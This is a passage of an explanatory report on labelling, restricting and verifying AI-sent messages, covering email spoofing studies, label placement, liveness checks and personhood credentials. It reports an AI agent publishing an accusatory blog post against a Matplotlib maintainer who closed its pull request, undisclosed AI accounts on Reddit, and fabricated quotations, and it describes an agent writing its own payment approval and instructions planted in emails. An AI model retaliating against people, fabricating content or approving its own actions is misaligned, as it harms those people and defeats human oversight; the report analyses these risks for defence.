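The 2019 experiments didn't compare a badge with a warning directly, so the recommendation rests partly on that earlier work. Active warnings also need a trigger, and Thompson and colleagues suggest warning people when a domain looks suspiciously like a popular one. The supplier's client could do this for bright-mill.example, the hyphenated lookalike, because brightmill.example is already in his contacts. It could not detect a lookalike of a company he has never dealt with.

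### Warnings on forged email

Email services usually detect when a message has failed authentication, so they could warn the recipient. For *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent forged messages in August 2017 to accounts they had opened at 35 popular services. At least one forgery reached the inbox at 33 of them, but only nine services displayed a warning in any of the tests. Of the 28 services with their own mobile apps, four displayed warnings in the app. Hu and Wang also read the same mail in three outside programs, including Outlook and Apple Mail, and none of these displayed a warning.

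Some clients made the forgeries more convincing. When the forged address belonged to someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 of the 35 services added the real person's photo, name card or past emails. The Czech service Seznam put a green tick beside one forged address, with the explanation "trusted address". These services may have changed their designs in the nine years since, but a new chat or email client could easily repeat the mistake by looking up Maria's photo from the address in the From line without waiting for the authentication result. Her photo would then appear beside an outsider's message. Hu and Wang recommend leaving out photos and message history whenever the client can't verify the address.

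Hu and Wang then tested whether a warning changes what people do. In a role-playing survey of 425 people, a text warning significantly reduced the number who said they would click a phishing link in each of the four emails tested. For a more realistic test, the researchers recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users for what looked like a survey about email habits. Ten days after the participants thought they had finished, the researchers sent them an email that appeared to come from the site where they had signed up. Half the messages included a warning that the service couldn't verify the sender.

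| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Share of openers who clicked | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The difference of 11.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a 3-point increase in the click rate to a 26-point reduction, so the warning may have been useless or very helpful. Even on the most favourable reading of the observed figures, more than a third of the people who opened a message with a warning still clicked.

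Later studies suggest why. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues gave 115 university students and staff fifteen minutes to work through a simulated inbox, without telling them that four of the emails were phishing. One person avoided all four, and 71 fell for three or four. Eye-tracking showed that people who paid more attention to the sender were less likely to be deceived, though they may have been more careful in general. In *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection* (2022), Zheng and Becker showed people only the sender, recipient and other header details, so that nothing else competed for their attention. For most of the phishing emails, fewer than 30% of participants spotted the deception. So drawing attention to "scheduler@bright-mill.example" isn't enough if the reader doesn't know what is wrong with it.

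A warning is more likely to work if it explains the problem. *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024) describes people reading email in virtual-reality headsets. About 75% of those who encountered a warning said they would leave the message alone, compared with 20% of those who encountered none. Email services put most warnings on messages already in the spam folder, so the folder may explain part of the gap. Participants found the general spam notice uninformative, but everyone who saw a specific one, such as "likely phishing" or a blocked sender, took it into account. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper about software that writes such explanations, cites a study in which warnings that interrupted people and explained the danger worked better than earlier designs for email.

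Readers may also welcome a way to ask for a message to be checked. In a small study of 27 professionals, Zheng and Becker (*Checking, nudging or scoring*) found that a "check" button and a suspicion score were the most useful of the three tools they designed. The button suits doubtful requests because it adds no work for the reader on other messages, but it doesn't help a reader who has no doubts.

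### Why an AI label is not an alarm

All these experiments counted it as a success when people stopped what they were doing, which is the wrong test for most AI labels. When Maria's agent moves Thursday's call, the supplier should read the new time and turn up. A label that made a tenth of recipients ignore such notices would be a failure, although the same effect would be a good result for a phishing warning.

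For the same reason, an AI label that people notice and then disregard may still have worked. The supplier might see that an agent sent the notice, decide that this doesn't matter for a phone call, and remember it a week later when he wants to dispute a price. Neither click counts nor the Chrome data would show that he had noticed the label.

An AI label should therefore look nothing like a warning. Readers already tend to trust people less for disclosing AI use, and a red triangle would also imply wrongdoing. Wording can do the same. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to imply an intent to mislead. A client can show a plain label such as "Sent by Maria's scheduling agent" in an ordinary colour and keep alarming colours for failed checks,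 with warnings such as "This message names Maria, but Brightmill didn't send it."

The older research on attention and imitation still applies, because an AI badge competes with the message for the reader's attention just as the padlock did, and outsiders have as much reason to copy it. People also appear to believe false labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw human and AI-made faces, each labelled as one or the other. When a label was false, their responses depended more on the label than on the true source. Someone who can forge a label may therefore be able to change a reader's judgement without altering the message.

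### Drawing the label where senders can't

Hu and Wang wrote the warning in their realistic test themselves, using HTML at the top of the email's body, and Yahoo Mail displayed it. The placement looked normal because most services with warnings also put them in the body. Any sender can use the same technique to write "Yahoo has confirmed this sender."

A client should instead draw its labels in a *protected display area*, a part of the screen where senders can't place text, pictures or formatting. The area should show only facts that the client's server has checked or that the client clearly attributes to someone. Senders control more of a chat program's screen than one might expect.

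| What the sender controls | How it could imitate a label | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | A small grey first line, "Reviewed by Maria" | Confine the message to its own box and draw the label outside |
| Display name | "Maria ✓" or "Maria (verified)" | Put the label on a separate line, and refuse names that contain label words or badge-like symbols |
| Profile picture | Maria's photo with a tick drawn in the corner | Never draw a real badge on top of the picture |
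| Status emoji | A robot or a tick after the name | Keep emoji off the label's line |
| Attached image or link preview | A picture of an entire message, label included | Frame the image inside the message box |

Blocking certain symbols is only a backup, because Unicode contains many characters that resemble a tick and people will find ones the filter has missed. The position of the label matters more. If the channel always puts it on its own line under the name, someone who has used the channel for a while may notice a tick in the wrong place. If the label is a badge overlapping the corner of the profile picture, they have no way to spot a fake, because a sender can paint an identical badge into the picture.

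Even when the area that displays a label is well protected, an attacker can draw a copy of it elsewhere. In a *picture-in-picture* attack, a web page displays an image of a whole browser window, complete with padlock and company name. Thompson and colleagues cite an early study of 27 people in which the company-name display didn't help them recognise this trick, even after training. A chat message could similarly contain a picture of another chat message. The client can make the copy less convincing by shrinking large images and adding a visible border. It can also let readers press a genuine label to open details in a panel outside the message box, although this helps only those who press it.

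The words inside the protected area need the same care. One researcher obtained an Extended Validation certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified", and browsers would have displayed that name in the space reserved for trustworthy information. Another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the well-known payments company and obtained a certificate for it. Both certificates were genuine. If a channel lets developers name their agents and displays the name as its own label, someone will eventually register "Verified Payments Agent". The client should display the checked domain next to any chosen name, and write "Brightmill names Maria as the responsible person" when Brightmill's claim is its only evidence.

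### Phones, notifications, quotations and exports

A label often disappears when the message appears outside the main window. Phones have less room, so developers remove what they consider secondary. Hu and Wang found that security warnings were among the first things removed. In August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away.

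Alternating the label with other information saves space, but people can miss the label. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people about AI labels on social platforms. At the time, Instagram's mobile app alternated the AI label and the location on one line under the account name. One participant said that after seeing "New York" there, they would assume they had read the line and not look again. Several participants wanted the label near the account name at the top, and one wanted it in the same place on every platform. On a narrow screen, a client can shorten "Sent by Maria's scheduling agent on her behalf" to "Maria's agent" and put the rest behind a tap, but the short form should stay visible at all times.

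A notification has no protected area, because the phone's operating system displays little more than a title and a few words. But the chat app chooses the title, so it can start the title of every agent's notification with "Agent:" and stop anyone else from using a name that starts that way. The supplier may read only the notification before he acts, so the app could let him accept a new meeting time from the lock screen but make him open the full message, with its label and any warning, before he accepts a change to an invoice.

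Quoting a message can also separate its words from its label. If the supplier uses the client's quote button, the client can keep a link to the original message and display its label beside the quoted words. If he pastes the words instead, he could have changed them, so the client should treat them as his. A forwarded message needs one label for the supplier who forwarded it and another for the agent that wrote it, and the client should display the agent's label only if it can still check the original.

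Nobody can protect a label in a screenshot. An outsider can edit the image, or type a false message into a copy of the program and take a screenshot of that. Channel owners can give people a better way to share a message, such as a link that opens the original with its current label for anyone who has permission to see it. Staff can then ask for the link whenever a message is important.

Exports are easier to control. When Brightmill downloads a year of chat for an audit, the file should have separate columns for the sending account, the access path, the sender's declaration and the result of each check. If the program writes "[AI]" into the message text instead, an auditor can't distinguish the system's label from the same four characters typed by a person. For media files, the client can write the label into the metadata. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, TikTok was the only one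 of four platforms that consistently wrote its own AI labels into the metadata of downloaded posts.

### Labels for people who listen to the screen

People who are blind or have low vision often use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, and may miss a badge that is only an icon or a colour. None of the 13 blind or low-vision people whom Ide and colleagues interviewed noticed a visible watermark or a single-line AI label, whereas some of the 15 sighted participants noticed each. The sample is too small to estimate a rate. One blind or low-vision participant said the page lacked proper headings, so there was no way to jump to the label. Another couldn't follow the screen reader because the video had started playing over it.

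Email warnings have had the same problem. In *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*, Yu, Ashok and colleagues worked with 41 people with visual impairments and found that Gmail's design made its phishing warning hard to notice with a screen reader. DePaul University's *Inclusive Security* page summarises another study as finding that warning banners on suspicious emails don't work for blind or low-vision people.

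People who use screen readers hear a label instead of seeing where it sits on the screen, so its place in the word order matters. The client should have the screen reader announce the sender, then the label, then the message: "Maria's scheduling agent. Not reviewed by a person. Could we move Thursday's call?" If the label came last, a listener might press "accept" before hearing it.

Labels are also easier to imitate in sound than on a screen. A screen reader normally uses one voice for everything, so a message that begins with the words "Verified sender" sounds just like a real label. The client can prevent this by putting its labels under a kind of heading that message content isn't allowed to create, and by announcing where the message begins. A short sound before genuine warnings could also help, if messages can't play it.

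### Whether to mark AI or people

A channel could label agents, people, or both. Labelling people is appealing because an honest agent's operator would gain little by evading the system, while a dishonest one would have to take some action to get a "human" badge. But it depends on readers noticing when the badge is missing, and the bank pictures and company names failed because people didn't notice their absence. It would also require a reliable check that a person wrote each message. Without one, Maria's colleague in sales would get a human badge on his four hundred AI-written notes.

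Labelling only agents' messages marks the ones readers may want to treat differently, but people may then assume that everything else is human. Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that carries no label. Labelling both human and AI messages removes some of the ambiguity, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that nobody has yet tested whether a "human-made" label also lowers confidence in content without one.

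For most workplaces, the best default is to label declared agents and leave other messages unlabelled. The help page and the panel behind each sender's name can explain that no label means no declaration was made. A "human" label makes sense only where the channel has checked that the sender is human, and it should name the check and its date.

### How often to label and when to interrupt

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, an effect known as *habituation*. Lee and Bauer looked for it by having one group log in twice instead of five times. When the picture was missing, 68% of that group still entered their passwords, compared with 75% of the group that logged in five times. The difference wasn't significant, but five logins are few compared with the thousands of messages an office worker reads in a year.

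Suppose the supplier receives 50 messages from agents each working day and one forgery a year. If his messaging client puts the same yellow banner on all of them, about one banner in 12,500 marks an attack, and he could reasonably stop reading them. If ordinary agent messages get a quiet label and only failed checks get a banner, he might see a few dozen banners a year and have a real chance of noticing the forgery.

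Every message from an agent should carry a label, since people often reach single messages through searches and notifications. The label can be short, such as the word "Agent" in the same place each time. The full explanation, including who is responsible for the agent and how to reach them, needs to be prominent only when a conversation starts or something changes. A message from a new agent, a new domain, or an account that used to belong to a person deserves more emphasis than another notice from a familiar agent. In a channel where nearly every post is an automatic alert, one line at the top can explain them all, and the label on each post can stay small.

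Interruptions have a cost that a designer can estimate roughly. Let $p$ be the chance that a message of a certain kind is harmful, $h$ the share of people who heed a warning, $L$ the loss they would avoid, and $c$ the cost of interrupting one reader. An active warning is worthwhile when

$$p\,h\,L > c.$$

If a request for new bank details has a 1 in 200 chance of being fraudulent, the fraud would lose €20,000, and 60% of people heed the warning, then interrupting is worth €60 on average, easily more than a minute of the supplier's time. For a notice that a call has moved, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a forgery that wastes €50 of somebody's time, interrupting is worth a third of a cent. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would justify a pop-up on every meeting notice. Habituation strengthens the case against such pop-ups, because each pointless interruption reduces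 $h$ for the warnings that matter.

Whether an AI wrote the request makes little difference here, so the client should interrupt the reader for new bank details from Maria as well as from her agent. The warning should also give him something to do, such as calling a number already in his address book.

Varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation, and *APOLLO* cites two studies that combined varied warnings with tailored explanations. But the AI label should stay the same, because people find it by its position and can recognise a copy only if the original never changes. For the supplier, the display might look like this.

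| Message | What the client displays | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's complaint, with AI spelling corrections | Her name and domain | None |
| Contract reply that the agent drafted and Maria reviewed | "Brightmill states: drafted by AI, reviewed by Maria" | None |
| The agent moves a call | "Maria's agent", with her contact details behind a tap | None |
| An outsider's message naming Maria as the responsible person | The outsider's own domain, no photo of Maria, and a banner explaining that Brightmill didn't send it | None until he clicks a link or replies |
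| New bank details, from anyone | The usual label for that sender | Full-screen notice before he can save them |

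## Separating or restricting AI messages and checking who is human

When an agent's message is only labeled, readers have to decide what to do about it. A channel's owner can make some of these decisions in advance by limiting where agents post, how much they post, who sees their posts, or whether they take part at all. The options below run roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | How people get around it |
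|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent accounts | Agents posting under a person's name | One more account to manage and eventually close | Pasting the agent's text into a personal account |
| Replies only in threads | Agents burying the main conversation | People may miss an urgent reply | Reposting the reply in the main channel |
| Dedicated rooms | Agents' working messages mixing with people's | People stop visiting the room | Inviting the agent into other rooms |
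| Rate limits | Floods of messages | Delays to honest bursts, such as sixty cancellations on a snowy morning | Opening more accounts |
| Reduced reach | The platform recommending undisclosed AI to strangers | Mistakes that the sender may never notice | Direct messages, bought followers or bought votes |
| Approval before posting | Messages that no person has released | The reviewer's time | Approving without reading |
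| Human-only spaces | Open participation by agents | The loss of useful agents, starting with the honest ones | Posing as a person |

Only rate limits and approval can apply to everyone and so work without identifying the agents first.

### Separate accounts, threads and rooms

If Maria's agent has its own account, Brightmill can suspend the agent without locking Maria out, and can tell from the server's log which of them acted. Discord requires separate accounts for bots. It has developers register them as applications and forbids people to automate ordinary user accounts.

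Since March 31, 2026, Reddit has shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register an account to get the label, which describes only the account. Reddit lets each community decide how to handle text that a person wrote with AI help, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity*.

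It is hard to say how many operators of automated accounts comply. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Its updated AI systems also prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). These figures include human spammers and cover only what Reddit catches, so they can't be used to estimate what share of undeclared agents its filters miss.

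In a workplace, noise is a more common problem than deception. Slack advises developers to have agents reply in threads, which are side conversations attached to one message, and to combine related notifications into one message. Suppose six people at Brightmill are discussing a late delivery, and one of them asks an agent where the lorry is. The agent can post its progress in a thread without interrupting the other five. But if the lorry has broken down, all six need to know, so the agent should post one line in the main channel, which a strict threads-only rule would prevent.

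Each of Slack's code channels is for a single coding task. When someone creates one from a message, Slack names the channel after the request, invites the person who asked and copies the original channel's privacy setting. The agent puts its code and previews in a side panel and uses messages for questions, decisions and short updates. When the task is done, the agent should post a summary in the original thread and archive the channel. The summary lets people learn the outcome without visiting the code channel, which addresses the main weakness of separate channels.

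Slack presents most of this as good practice for developers, and a badly designed agent may ignore it. To be sure that an agent stays in its room, Brightmill has to withhold permission to post anywhere else.

### arXiv's limit on everyone

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

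This limit applies without anyone having to judge whether an AI wrote a paper, so no one faces an accusation based on their writing style. It is also crude, because a professor who wrote three good papers by hand has to hold one back, while someone who generated a single worthless paper can post it.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while doubling in two years requires growth of about 2.9% a month, so growth showed no sign of slowing. One month is weak evidence, particularly since October is often busy for arXiv. But there was little reason to expect a fall, because the limit affects only a submitter's third and later papers, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

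The total may also be the wrong measure. If a moderator used to receive fifteen thin papers a month from one account and now receives two, the limit has helped, even if more people are submitting. The number of submitters who hit the limit, and what they did next, would be better evidence.

WhatsApp has another restriction that works without detecting AI. Businesses can send ordinary service messages only in reply to a user and within a 24-hour window, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). An AI agent therefore can't use these messages to contact strangers, no matter how many it could write.

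A per-account limit works only as well as the limit on how many accounts one operator can have. Brightmill issues its own accounts, so it can count them, but on an open network one operator can run a hundred agents under a hundred names. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) proposed tying each automated sender to a physical security chip, which signs its messages with a key that nobody can copy. A hundred well-trusted identities would then require a hundred chips. Senders without a chip could still take part at a lower trust level. The draft states that a signature proves the presence of the hardware, not where the message was composed. It excludes individual human users because their loss of privacy would be disproportionate. That version of the draft expired on October 31, 2026.

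### Reduced reach on Instagram

On August 31, 2026, Instagram announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled profiles that feature an AI-generated person. It introduced the label in May as "AI creator" and has now renamed it "AI generated profile". Instagram said it made the change because people dislike following a profile that seems human and later learning that the person in it is not (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*). The rule does not apply to real people who use AI tools, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026).

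AI-generated profiles keep their normal distribution on Instagram if their owners label them. If Instagram detects an unlabelled one, it notifies the owner, who can check the Account Status page to see whether the profile is still eligible for recommendations (Net Influencer, *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*).

These incentives are sensible. People who hide AI use now risk losing recommendations as well as trust, while Instagram doesn't penalize those who disclose it, though they may still lose followers. But it is doubtful that Instagram will catch people who hide it, since it missed most of the AI-made images and videos in Indicator's March audit. It may do better with whole profiles, because two hundred pictures of the same invented woman provide far more evidence than one. An audit of profiles would settle that, and until someone carries one out, the announcement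 doesn't show whether people are following the policy.

Mistakes are also hard to correct when people can't tell what has happened to them. Pole-dancing creators who had dealt with Instagram's Account Status tools found them opaque, ineffective and discriminatory, according to LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators*. The study wasn't about AI, but an artist whom Instagram mistakes for an AI persona would have to use the same tools.

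Reducing reach does not affect direct messages, and where votes determine what people see, reach can be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found Reddit upvotes for sale at two cents each. It estimates that twenty votes, which cost 40 cents, are enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

### Approving messages, tasks and services

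An agent can also draft a message and wait for a person to approve it. Slack recommends showing a preview that the person can approve, modify or reject. If Maria's agent writes sixty messages a day, spending half a minute on each takes her half an hour, while spending three seconds on each leaves her too little time to review them.

English Wikipedia reviews bots by task instead. An operator describes what a bot will do, usually runs a short trial, and needs approval before the bot carries out the task on its own. Brightmill could do the same by checking twenty of the agent's rescheduling notices, approving that task, and still holding the agent's other messages until Maria releases them. Reviewers only have to check each task once, but they may not notice if the agent's behaviour changes later, for example after its operator switches to a new model.

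Meta restricts AI on WhatsApp's business platform by type of service. Since January 15, 2026, it has barred AI companies from offering general-purpose assistants there, except where the law requires Meta to allow them. Businesses can still use AI to answer their own customers, as 9to5Mac notes, so an airline can keep its chatbot. Meta can enforce this rule more easily than a rule about who wrote each message, because companies on the platform have accounts with Meta and send their messages through its interface.

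But Meta offers its own assistant inside WhatsApp, and the rule keeps out competitors. According to Visito AI, which sells chatbots for WhatsApp, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, Italy's competition authority objected, and Brazil's ordered a suspension. By October 2026, Meta was allowing general-purpose assistants to message users in Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, and charging the AI companies for those messages only in Brazil. Whether a chatbot may answer depends on the country code of the user's phone number. A company that restricts AI on a channel where it also sells AI should expect people to question its motives.

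### A human-only rule at Matplotlib

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and in February 2026 their policy required a human in the loop for new code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, had found a possible speed improvement and written it up as a "good first issue", a task meant for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took longer than making the change himself would have, but the point was to give a newcomer low-stakes practice.

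An account named crabby-rathbun submitted the change instead, using a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The programmer Willison (2026) identifies it as pull request 31132. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that named him and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

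The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked day and night. The operator came forward anonymously several days later and said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. The file that defined the agent's personality included an instruction not to stand down if the agent was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. In support of the last possibility, he cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, although some of them may have been prompting real agents.

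The rule gave Shambaugh a reason to close the request without a long review, so effort meant for a beginner did not go to a program. The benefit here was small because the maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The rule did not stop the agent from submitting code, because GitHub, which hosts the project, let it open the pull request anyway. The rule also did not apply to the agent's blog. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. He replied on the pull request that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct, but he had no way to find that person. Meanwhile, the agent kept trying to submit code to other projects. Shambaugh wants rules, which platforms would have to enforce, that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners.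 GitHub could have helped by letting an agent's account open pull requests only if it had a responsible person who could be reached.

It also mattered that this agent was easy to recognise. Its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. A human-only rule therefore disadvantages honest operators first, and another operator could conclude from this case that an agent with a human name and no emoji would have had its code reviewed.

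Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists using agents to open issues, submit code or comment as an unacceptable use of AI. People may still use AI to understand the code, get ideas or proofread their comments, and the maintainers ask them to disclose this on the submission form. The maintainers reject low-value contributions that they "believe are AI generated", though they may be wrong. Under the guide, first-time contributors should also wait until the maintainers have accepted or closed their first pull request before opening a second, a rule that the maintainers can apply without judging whether AI was used.

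Undisclosed agents are harder to keep out. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum whose rules prohibited them. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators eventually counted about 1,700 AI comments. Reddit may have hidden the 21 accounts' posts because the accounts behaved like new spam accounts, so this doesn't show that anyone recognised them as AI.

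Blocking AI from a page may also lead it to invent what the page says. The news site Ars Technica published quotations from Shambaugh about the incident that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He guesses that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and made up something plausible.

### How liveness checks work

A platform can ask a suspicious account to prove that a person is using it. X began doing this in October 2026. The company says "unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers the check, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The account holder then submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera.

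Reddit likewise checks only accounts that look automated, such as those that post unusually fast, and may restrict those that fail. According to TechSpot, chief executive Steve Huffman told users the aim is to confirm there is a person behind the account, "not who that ...".

Software can check a selfie video for signs that the camera is filming a real face at that moment. iDenfy's *What Is Liveness Detection?* describes how the software analyses the image's texture, optics and digital traces. Attackers try to fool the software with a printed photograph, a video played on another screen or a realistic mask. "Active" checks ask the person to blink, smile or turn their head, while "passive" checks need no action and can work from a single image. Ping Identity, which sells such checks, warns that deepfakes can get past active ones.

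A liveness check does not compare a person's face with any other face, so the same person can pass it for one account after another unless the platform adds a step. The methods X and Reddit use differ a good deal on this point.

| Method | What a pass shows | Can one person pass for many accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie video, liveness only | A live person was at the camera | Yes |
| Face ID or Touch ID | Someone enrolled on the device unlocked it | Yes |
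| Passkey (a login key held on a phone or security key) | Someone, or some program, could use the key | Yes |
| World ID | The holder enrolled as a unique person | Not if each account needs its own credential |
| Government document | The document names a real person | Not if the platform checks for repeats |

If X wrongly suspects a person and triggers a check, they can usually clear themselves in a minute, whereas a mistaken tag from an AI-writing detector stays on the post until somebody removes it. But the check only shows that a person was present at the time, so an operator can pass it and hand the account back to the agent. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* suggests a check at every login to limit bots. This makes more work for the operator, but an agent can still take over once the person has logged in.

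X and Reddit announced these checks too recently for there to be much evidence about compliance. A high pass rate would also be ambiguous, since it could mean either that X was flagging mostly innocent people or that bot operators found the test easy.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to prove that an account belongs to a person while limiting how many accounts that person can have. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and the holder must be able to use it at different services without those services or the issuer being able to connect the accounts. The paper leaves the details of the design open.

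1. Maria goes to an issuer, which might be a government office. It checks that she is a real person and has not already enrolled.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, $k$. The issuer signs it in a form that hides the number, so the issuer never learns $k$.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name, $s$:

$$n_s = H(k, s),$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

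4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that the issuer signed the secret behind it. The proof reveals neither the secret nor Maria's name.

If Maria tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse it. If she joins a different forum, $s$ changes and so does the pseudonym, so the two forums can't discover that they share a member by comparing their lists.

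World ID is the best-known system of this kind in use. Its maker, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, enrols people by scanning their irises with a special camera. Reddit accepts World ID but also accepts passkeys and Face ID, so the owner of a suspected account doesn't have to prove that they have only one account.

These credentials are mainly useful for making other restrictions harder to evade. Someone who sells twenty upvotes would need twenty different people's credentials. A ban would cover any new account the person opened on the same site, and a limit of ten messages a day would apply across all of a person's accounts.

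None of these checks shows who wrote a message. Maria's colleague in sales would pass every check in the table and could still paste in his AI-written notes. A channel can therefore display "A person verified this account on October 12", but it shouldn't display "Written by a human" on that basis.

### Privacy, exclusion and rented accounts

Many people have good reasons not to show their face to a platform. They may be writing about an illness or an abusive employer, and a leak could expose them. A promise to delete the data helps a little. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* states that the company deletes the numerical description of a face immediately after the comparison, but users have to trust that it does. Personhood credentials protect users better because the cryptography prevents the forum from learning their names. However, the issuer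 needs some lasting record of the people who have enrolled so that it can recognise them. And if every site demanded a credential, whoever issued them could shut a person out of much of the internet. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, which reduces that power but lets someone collect more than one credential.

Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A person may lack a recent phone or identity papers, or have a disability that makes it hard to film their face or wave. Some disabled people use software that types or clicks for them, which could itself trigger a check. Meta lets people who decline facial recognition go through manual review or confirm their identity in another way. Such alternatives are necessary, but fraudsters can use them too, and a two-week queue still excludes people. A channel should require checks only for actions that need them. On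 the Philadelphia tip site, even a perfectly private check would probably scare off some witnesses.

The most practical objection to verification is that people can rent out their accounts. Novaknown describes brands buying old Reddit accounts to make planted posts look authentic. Verified accounts should fetch a higher price. Verification may achieve little without a tight limit on posting. In a hypothetical case, someone rents out a credential for €5 a month and a forum allows twenty posts a day, so a spammer gets 600 posts for less than a cent each. With a limit of one post a day, each post would cost about 17 cents.

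Defenders of credentials reply that a person who has only one will hesitate to lend it, since a ban would affect them as well. This argument is much more persuasive for someone who uses the forum every day than for someone who has never heard of it and needs the €5. Issuers can make credentials expire, and services can ask for a fresh fingerprint before important actions, but neither measure stops a willing accomplice. Credentials make it more expensive to run many fake accounts, and a channel owner has to judge whether the added expense is enough to deter abuse.

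### Keeping approvals where agents cannot write

Some messages give permission for an action. Suppose Brightmill's agent prepares a €20,000 payment to a new bank account, and the finance manager approves payments by replying "approved" to an email. If the agent can also send mail from the manager's account, a fault, an ambiguous instruction or an outsider's trick could lead it to write the approval itself. The reply would pass every authentication check because it came from the manager's account.

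High-stakes approvals therefore belong in a channel that no agent can write to. The agent may add a request to the queue, but it must have no password, key or open session that would let it answer requests. For example, the manager could approve requests by fingerprint in a phone app, provided that the agent can't operate the phone. Approval shouldn't rely on a confirmation button in a browser that the agent controls, since the agent could press it.

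The approval screen should take the amount and the account number from the payment system, not from the agent's summary, and any later change to either should cancel the approval. The manager can still press "approve" without reading. Brightmill should reserve the separate channel for a few kinds of decision, such as new bank details, large payments and changes to an agent's own permissions, so that requests there are rare enough to get the manager's attention.

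## Labelling messages that an AI will read

Suppose the supplier now has an agent too, which reads his mail, answers scheduling requests and updates his calendar. When Maria's agent writes to move a call, a language model reads the message first, and the supplier may never see it. The model receives text, so a coloured badge is no use. It is less likely than a busy person to overlook a label, but it may follow an instruction that a person would have ignored.

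### Four roles in one sequence of text

The software that runs an agent keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role. Before every reply, it joins the list into a single sequence of text, with special markers that show where each message starts and which role it has. The model then continues the sequence.

| Role | What it normally holds | In the supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from whoever built or runs the agent | Rules about his calendar and whom the agent may write to |
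| User | Requests from the person the agent works for | His request to deal with the morning's mail |
| Assistant | The model's own earlier output | Replies it has already drafted |
| Tool | Results from other software | The text of the emails it fetched |

Developers train models to give these roles different weight, but this is only a learned behavior, and an order inside an email can use exactly the same words as one from the supplier.

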